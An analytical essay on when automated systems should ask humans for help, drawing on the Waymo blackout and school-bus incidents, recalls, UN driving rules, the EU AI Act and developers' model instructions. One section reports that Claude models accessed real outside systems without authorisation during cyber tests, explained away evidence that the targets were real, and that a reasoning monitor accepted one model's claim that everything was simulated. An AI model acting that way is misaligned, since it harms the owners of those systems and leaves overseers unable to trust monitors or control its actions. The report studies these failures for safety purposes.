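On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that this was the safest choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for replies on streets that were already jammed.

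City officials examined the results at a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. Fortune put the company's San Francisco fleet in the hundreds, so the authority's figure may count some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the outage. Waymo apologised and told the hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed its hotline for emergency services. It declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote staff it has per car.

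Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and argued that the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo paused service that evening.

Even if each request was sensible on its own, together the requests made the streets more dangerous. The rule for deciding when to ask depends on knowing the burden of each review, and in the blackout that burden grew with every car that joined the queue.

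### When requests outrun answers

Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 doubtful cases an hour and its staff can answer 60 questions an hour. If the cars ask for help in 4% of cases, the staff get 40 questions an hour and can keep up. If the cars ask in 40% of cases, the staff get 400, and the queue grows by 340 cars every hour. A car that asks at the end of the first hour will wait five hours and 40 minutes for an answer.

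The backlog can also outlast its cause. After three hours, 1,020 cars are waiting. If the power then returns and the request rate falls back to 4%, the staff can clear only 20 old requests an hour, so clearing the backlog would take 51 hours. In practice, most of the old requests would lapse once the traffic lights came back on, if the cars withdrew them. Waymo's cars apparently do this often. Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive* reports that the company told a US senator that the driving system resolves most of its requests before a human responds.

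The limit in this example is a request rate of 6%, but delays become noticeable before that. If one assistant takes a minute per question on average, and both the arrivals and the time per answer vary at random, the standard formula for the average time from question to answer is

average time = 1 / (answers per hour − questions per hour)

At 40 questions an hour this is three minutes, and at 55 it is 12 minutes.

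Staffing for the average number of requests works when cars ask for help for unrelated reasons. With 1,000 independent cases an hour and a 4% chance of a request in each, requests would exceed 60 in only about one hour in a thousand. A blackout gives every car in the area the same reason to ask at the same time, so the requests are no longer independent. Such an event barely changes the annual average, since ten hours at a 40% request rate would raise it only from 4% to about 4.04%.

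An office agent can produce the same kind of surge. If every garage in the insurer's network adopts the new claim form on the first of the month, an agent that correctly asks about each unfamiliar form may overwhelm the claims handler with questions by lunchtime.

### Asking less, hiring more or waiting somewhere safer

After the outage, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively" and request help less often. In effect, one message to the whole fleet replaces hundreds of identical requests. This is partly an improvement in detection, because a dark signal might mean a broken light, a fault in the car's camera or an outage, and information about the outage reduces that uncertainty.

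But a car can also become more decisive just because its developers raised the threshold for asking for help, which would let more mistakes through. Nobody outside Waymo can tell how much of the change comes from better information, since the company has not published how often its cars ask or how often they would have been right without help. During the blackout, police also directed traffic by hand at some junctions, so those did not work like four-way stops. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its software to improve how cars respond to officers controlling junctions, after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions and then briefly lost sight of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) does not connect that collision with the blackout remedy, but the collision shows that a car can lose track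 of the officer controlling a junction even when its software registers no problem.

Hiring enough staff for the worst hour would be expensive. In the example above, the company would need nearly seven times as many assistants, most of whom would have little to do for the rest of the year. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If 1,000 cars asked for help at once and each request took one of the 70 assistants a minute, the last car would wait about 14 minutes, and it might need help again at the next junction. Sharing staff between cities helps with a local blackout, but not with a software fault that affects every city at the same time.

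The order in which staff answer requests also matters. In the commentary *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suspects that companies lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. Some of the stalled Waymo cars were blocking others, so staff who answered requests strictly in the order they arrived might clear a car to move while another car still blocked it. Waymo later told the city hearing that it had created a form of triage.

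Smith's main concern is what a car does while it waits. Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Smith wants the definition to exclude pausing in a live traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not. A car that has to stop there until somebody answers still depends on people, even if it rarely asks for help.

Under the cost rule, when waits are long, a car that can park safely can still ask for help in cases where a car stuck in a junction would have to guess. Suppose that a mistake at a dark junction does 1,000 units of harm, an assistant is wrong 1% of the time, and each minute that a car blocks the junction does 1 unit of harm. With a one-minute wait, the car should ask whenever its chance of error exceeds 1.1%. With a wait of five hours and 40 minutes, the threshold rises to 35%. If the car can spend that longer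 wait at the kerb, where each minute does only 0.05 units of harm, the threshold is 2.7%.

Cars can't always park in gridlock, so a company also needs a rule for when to stop sending them out. Such a rule can take effect quickly, since in the example the queue reaches 30 cars, or half an hour's wait, about five minutes after the request rate jumps. For dark signals, the best response seems to be combining Waymo's shared information with kerbside waiting and an early suspension of service. Extra staff would help most with the unusual questions that remain.

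### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

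The car detected the bus, stopped, asked for help and waited. The remote assistant then made a mistake, as experiments on take-over and automation bias suggest people sometimes will. The NTSB has not explained why. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on remote assistance at seven companies, raises the possibility that a slow connection gave the assistant an outdated picture. A slow connection seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Waymo's median delay from its US centres is 150 milliseconds and the bus had been stopped long enough for several vehicles to pass it.

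The question itself may have contributed. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and "No" could answer either. Asking only whether the red lights were flashing, and offering "I can't tell" as a reply, would have left less room for misunderstanding.

All seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo said its system can reject suggestions "if it deems it appropriate". That protection is weakest when a car most needs advice, because a car that can't tell for itself whether the signals are active has little basis for rejecting the answer it gets.

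A car can still require stronger evidence for a dangerous action than for a safe one. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the signals are active, and assistants get such questions wrong 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.6 × 0.02) / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.98) ≈ 3%

If passing a bus that is loading children is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly for it to leave, the car should move only when the chance that the bus is loading is below about 0.1%. One assistant's "No" isn't nearly enough. A second "No" from another assistant would bring the chance down to 0.06%, but only if their mistakes were independent, which is doubtful when both are looking at the same pictures. The car should have stayed where it was until the bus left, since that does little harm compared with waiting for hours in a dark junction.

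The NTSB released this account in March 2026, and there appear to be no later findings on the incident. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### An update that made cars move off

The car in Austin asked for help, but the previous autumn other Waymo cars had passed school buses because of a software fault that gave them no reason to ask. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Waymo traced the behaviour to an August 2025 software release that changed how its cars predict what other vehicles will do. Waymo had already designed its cars to avoid holding up buses. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and then drive on to clear the road.

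An update made the system worse while it kept running smoothly. The car detected the bus correctly but acted on a mistaken prediction that raised no alarm. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September 2025, and engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. They finished installing a correction on 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault.

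The correction did not end the violations. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could guarantee compliance, and that the company refused. By November 2026 the regulator had opened a new inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents under review came after Waymo had installed the correction, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*).

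Koopman asks what evidence should make a company take its fleet off the road when it knows its cars are breaking a traffic law. The assistant who answers one car's question can't settle this, because they see only one bus on one street.

### Floods and closed freeways

A car can also detect a danger and respond too weakly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. The restriction was quick to introduce because it didn't require the cars to judge water better, but it works only for floods that the company can anticipate.

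Roadworks were harder for Waymo's cars. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones six times, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May events to cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A car that doesn't recognise the zone won't ask for help with it, and if a car recognises the zone but gives it too little weight, its uncertainty may never reach the threshold for asking.

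A shared cause can make the cars in a fleet fail together without asking for help, just as it can make them all ask at once. Seven cars with the same software met cones on the same day and made the same mistake. Because they belonged to one fleet, a monitor that compared their routes with a list of planned closures could have warned the other six when the first car entered a closed area.

Waymo's remedy in June 2026 included better recognition of construction zones, lower speeds when a car detects that it may be in one, and more ability for remote staff to help a car that has entered one. After the blackout, by contrast, the company had reduced requests for help. The two remedies are consistent because the risks differ. A car at a dark junction can usually proceed correctly without help, and it blocks other people while it waits. Among construction workers at freeway speed, a car may not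 respond correctly on its own, and a mistake could kill someone.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that despite the new software, there were eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo met a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, and briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused on first meeting such a roadblock, but slowing down and staying behind it. Most drivers can do this without knowing the rule, because staying back is a safe response to police behaviour they don't understand.

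California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling their repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide, so for now its cars no longer decide whether to enter freeway construction zones. The company reported no collisions or injuries from cars entering closed lanes, and it was still working on a final remedy at the end of the month.

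### Models that explained away the evidence

The construction-zone incidents don't show whether the cars detected the danger. In four incidents at Anthropic, investigators could read the models' reasoning, which often mentioned evidence that should have made the models stop. The company's September 2026 assessment describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The exercises ran for roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work without human input.

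Anthropic identifies two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of the task. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that its surroundings were simulated. Investigators reran the episode from various points with clearer evidence that the surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it acted much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

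Another model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real, drew the wrong conclusion, and stopped as soon as it realised its mistake. But in most reruns it carried on, so the one good outcome was poor evidence of how it usually behaved. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and assumed, almost without question, that the exercise included it. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised this, it went ahead much less often. It did not ask whether it had permission, though a short answer from the person in charge might have settled the question.

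In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth, but the case suggests that an agent needs a working way to stop. If an exercise ends only when the agent finds a solution, an agent that concludes it should not continue has no way to act on that conclusion.

These incidents also suggest that people can't always rely on an agent's reasoning to catch such failures. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the models' reasoning after the event. They caught the other incidents they were tested on but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in July, when it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because of the models'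 stated belief that the targets were simulated. It now regrets making such strong claims on that basis.

Investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the incident without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than the model with the full history. This supports the earlier suggestion of checking an agent against a fresh copy. If the two disagreed, the agent would have a reason to pause and ask a person.

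Anthropic stresses that the models never tried to hide what they had done, and it considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. In a simulated version of the scenario, newer models took seriously harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models correctly said they thought the test was a simulation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

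### What the reports leave out

Investigators study requests that went wrong, so incident reports can't show how often requests succeed. If the assistant in Michigan had answered "Yes", the car would have waited until the bus left, and nobody would have investigated.

The number of failures means little without the number of requests for help. Suppose one fleet makes 10,000 requests a week and gets right answers to 99% of them, while another makes 1,000 and gets right answers to 90%. Each fleet receives 100 wrong answers a week. If one wrong answer in 100 leads to a reported incident, both fleets will have about one such incident a week, even though the second fleet's staff are ten times as likely to answer a given request wrongly.

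Companies have these numbers but have not released them. All seven companies that Markey's office wrote to refused to disclose how often their remote staff help. Even for the blackout, the public record includes how many dark signals Waymo's cars crossed, but not how many crossings followed a request for help, how long the cars waited, or how often the remote assistant's answer changed what the car did.

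Known failures also depend on who is watching. Koopman points out that most of the school-bus reports came from Austin because its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, while reports from Atlanta relied on people who happened to see a violation. A fall in citations could therefore mean better driving or less observation. The harm a car causes by stopping badly can also be hard to count. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* mentions an Austin police officer who had to leave the scene of a mass shooting to move a stalled Waymo, and a record of the car's own safety might not include that.

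The Austin bus case also shows why investigators need a comparison. Six vehicles passed the bus, and people were driving five of them. To judge whether asking helped, an investigator would need to know what the car would have done without an answer and what human drivers do in the same place. Waymo could estimate this by logging the action each car planned before it asked, then having independent reviewers judge a random sample of requests, including the many that ended without incident.

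Anthropic's search for further incidents shows that hundreds of millions of ordinary records can be searched. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents because it left out some relevant tests. The company then ran an automatic filter over roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found no other case as severe. A similar search could look for moments when a model stopped and asked, and count how many of those questions a person answered correctly and in time.

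## What laws and developers' rules require

United Nations Regulation 157, on *automated lane keeping systems*, contains one of the clearest legal duties to ask for help. These systems drive a car on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else but stays ready to take over. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to it.

### A warning with a time limit

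When the system reaches the limits of what it can handle or detects a fault in itself, it must issue a *transition demand*, a signal telling the driver to take over. According to the regulation's introduction, which MarkLines reproduces, the car must also immediately suspend anything else the driver was doing on its displays, such as watching a film. The system keeps driving while it waits. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must begin a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which normally means slowing to a stop with the hazard lights on. Unless there is a severe failure, it must give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before starting this manoeuvre.

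Ten seconds is about three times the average take-over time in driving experiments. If the system knows that it will have to hand over, for example because the motorway ends, it must ask early enough to stop before that point even if the driver never responds. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records an amendment that raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h. At that speed, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared then takes about another 160 metres, so the system has to ask at least 520 metres before the motorway ends.

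An office agent could count backwards in the same way. If a payment will go out automatically at 5 pm, handlers take up to an hour to reply, and putting the payment on hold takes ten minutes, the agent should ask for help by 3:50.

The duty to warn the driver depends on the system detecting the problem, and some of Waymo's cars may have failed to detect problems in construction zones.

### Cars with nobody at the wheel

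In June 2026, a UN forum voted for rules that also cover fully driverless cars. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) explains that the forum voted twice on identical rules because two treaties with different members govern vehicle standards. Carmakers don't have to follow the rules yet.

The rules under the older treaty, from 1958, are still a draft. The United Nations (2026) sent draft Regulation 185 to the parties on 30 July, and they have six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties object. That would take 13 objections, which is unlikely because the June vote was unanimous.

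The second treaty, from 1998, includes the United States and China. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party should start its own process for adopting some or all of the rules, but may conclude that it can't. China has published its own mandatory standard, which GlobalAutoRegs says will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027. The EU already approves driverless vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

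According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, the new rules require systems that need a *fallback user*, a person who can take over, to check that this person is ready before transferring control. If the person doesn't respond, or there is nobody to ask, the car must put itself into a *mitigated risk condition*, a state meant to reduce the danger. Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* (2026) explains that manufacturers must also monitor their cars in use and report safety incidents and system failures.

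Some details of the handover are still unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs summarises working papers from September and October 2026 in which Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group propose changes. They say the text doesn't clearly define when a handover started by the system begins. If the system first tells the user to get ready and only later asks them to take over, the time allowed could run from either message. The proposals would not count the first message as the start. They would also require the user to respond appropriately before the system treats them as engaged.

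Another paper, from the UK, suggests that countries may need new requirements for what a car does when expected remote help doesn't come. This happened to Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout. A rule that requires a car to ask for help is incomplete unless it also limits how long and where the car may wait. In the United States, NHTSA is considering a chapter on remote assistance for its updated guidance, but the guidance is voluntary and the comment period runs until July 2027.

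### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its duties on companies and other organisations. Its strictest requirements cover *high-risk* systems, which include those for certain sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or pricing life and health insurance, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The table lists five articles of the Act, as adopted in 2024, that deal with failure. A *provider* develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a *deployer* uses the system in its work.

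| Article | Who must act | Main duty | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can monitor it, detect malfunctions, override it and stop it safely | Before sale |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Provider | Make the system appropriately accurate and as resilient to faults as possible, and state its accuracy in the instructions | Throughout the system's life |
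| 26, duties of deployers | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor it; if it may present a risk, suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities | Without undue delay |
| 72, monitoring after sale | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs | Throughout the system's life |
| 73, serious incidents | Provider | Report the incident to the authorities | Within 15 days of learning of it, 10 for a death, or 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

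None of these articles plainly requires a system to report that it has become unreliable. Article 14 comes closest, since it requires that the people overseeing a system be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. A regulator could argue that overseers can't detect these problems if the system doesn't indicate when its outputs are uncertain. A provider could reply that separate monitoring software, or regular checks against cases with known answers, would be enough.

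The provider's reading has a practical advantage, because outside checks can reveal faults the system can't notice. But it would allow a system to guess at an ambiguous case without asking anyone, as long as its overall performance stayed acceptable. Technical standards could settle the question, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists their delay as one reason complying has been harder than expected.

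The amendment postponed the main duties. Under the revised *Article 113*, Articles 14, 15 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. The postponement doesn't list Articles 72 and 73, but they will probably have little effect before those dates, because they cover only high-risk systems and the rules defining which systems are high-risk don't start until then.

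Once the duties apply, a hospital that suspects its sepsis model has become dangerous will have to suspend it, much as Michigan's did in 2020. Gradual decline is less likely to trigger a response. For example, a recruitment system could get steadily worse at reading foreign qualifications and reject good applicants for months. The 15-day period for reporting a serious incident begins only when the provider or deployer becomes aware of it, so poor monitoring can delay the report indefinitely.

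The Act also leaves out many systems that need to ask for help. The insurer's agent would probably not count as high-risk, because the motor claims it handles are not among the listed sensitive uses. Cars fall mostly under their own laws, which the European Union plans to align with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### What developers tell their models

AI companies also write instructions for their models. Anthropic's *constitution* sets out how Claude should behave and helps shape its training, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes the behaviour the company wants from its models. These documents are not laws, and a model may not always follow them.

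OpenAI (2025), in its October 2025 Model Spec, tells a model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world. An AI agent handling claims could therefore choose a file name without asking, but should ask which of two people to pay.

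Anthropic similarly distinguishes missing information, which an agent can often look up, from questions about preferences or intentions, which only the user can settle. It says its constitution favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time and encourages Claude to keep working where it can. It considers a pause most worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action, which is consistent with the cost rule.

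Anthropic wants Claude to avoid pausing too often or too rarely, but its account of the training emphasises preventing Claude from pausing too rarely. In that training, Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations and reinforces the choice to pause. Avoiding both errors also depends on rewarding Claude for proceeding when everything is clear.

Neither company gives a numerical threshold for asking, and a single number would suit few tasks. Users can instead set fixed rules for particular actions. In Anthropic's apps, they can allow an action, require approval for it or block it. A business could also have Claude flag every expense above a hundred dollars. Such a rule works even when the model fails to detect a problem, but it may produce many needless requests.

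Both documents also call for honesty about failures. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution says Claude should be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is, and any mistakes it made. The Model Spec says models should express uncertainty and be open about their actions. These instructions can't make a model report a fault it hasn't detected, such as the scanner's missing digits.

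Outsiders can read these instructions but can't easily check how well models follow them. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no rigorous, standardised way to compare how reliably agents reveal uncertainty. It says companies use their own tests, which no one verifies independently, and suggests that standards bodies such as NIST maintain shared ones.

### Halfway through an irreversible task

Suppose the insurer asks an agent to permanently delete 10,000 claims that are more than seven years old. After 4,000 deletions, the agent finds an instruction to keep every disputed claim. The next claim on its list is disputed.

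Both developers' instructions give the agent good reason to leave that claim alone and ask, but their rules for resolving contradictions differ. Under the January 2026 constitution, Claude should follow the more cautious of two conflicting instructions from a business, so the agent would keep the claim.

OpenAI ranks instructions by their source. If the insurer set up the agent with the rule about disputed claims and an employee later ordered the deletions, the insurer's rule takes priority and the agent keeps the claim. If both instructions came from the same source, the later one generally replaces the earlier one, so that rule alone would favour deletion if the order to delete came later. The agent should still ask, because the person who gave the order may have forgotten about disputed claims, and nobody can restore a deleted one.

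The AI Act would probably not cover this agent. Even if it did, it would require the insurer to have someone who could stop the deletions, but would not plainly require the agent to alert that person. The driving rules don't apply to databases, but they offer a more complete procedure, in which the system warns a person, keeps control while it waits, and moves to a safe state if nobody replies. For the deletion task, a safe state would mean leaving the remaining 6,000 claims untouched. The agent could keep deleting clearly undisputed claims only if it was confident that the contradiction didn't affect them.

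Some tasks can't be paused safely partway through. Suppose a travel agent program has cancelled a flight and is about to book the last seat on the next one when it finds two conflicting instructions about the fare. If booking has a 20% chance of being a mistake that would cost 300, its expected loss is 60. If waiting for an answer has a 40% chance of losing the seat, which would cost 400, its expected loss is 160. The program should book the seat and tell the traveller immediately. If the chance of a mistake were 60%, the expected loss from booking would be 180, and the program should wait. The general preference for asking before an irreversible step doesn't settle such cases, because waiting can also have irreversible consequences.

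The developers' instructions also leave practical questions to whoever sets up the agent. The insurer must decide how long the agent should wait, and whom it should ask if the employee who gave the order has gone home. The insurer also needs a plan for the 4,000 claims already deleted, some of which may have been disputed. The agent has a duty to be honest about mistakes, so it has reason to report this possibility now, while backups may still exist.

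The contradiction may also have a simpler explanation. The employee may have told the agent at the start that disputed claims over seven years old could be deleted, and a fault may have erased that message from the agent's memory, as the Claude Code bug erased past reasoning. If the agent asks only which instruction applies, the employee will repeat the answer and the fault will remain. None of these laws or instructions plainly requires the agent to mention that its records may be incomplete. If the agent did so, the employee could recognise that a message was missing and have someone check what else the agent had lost.
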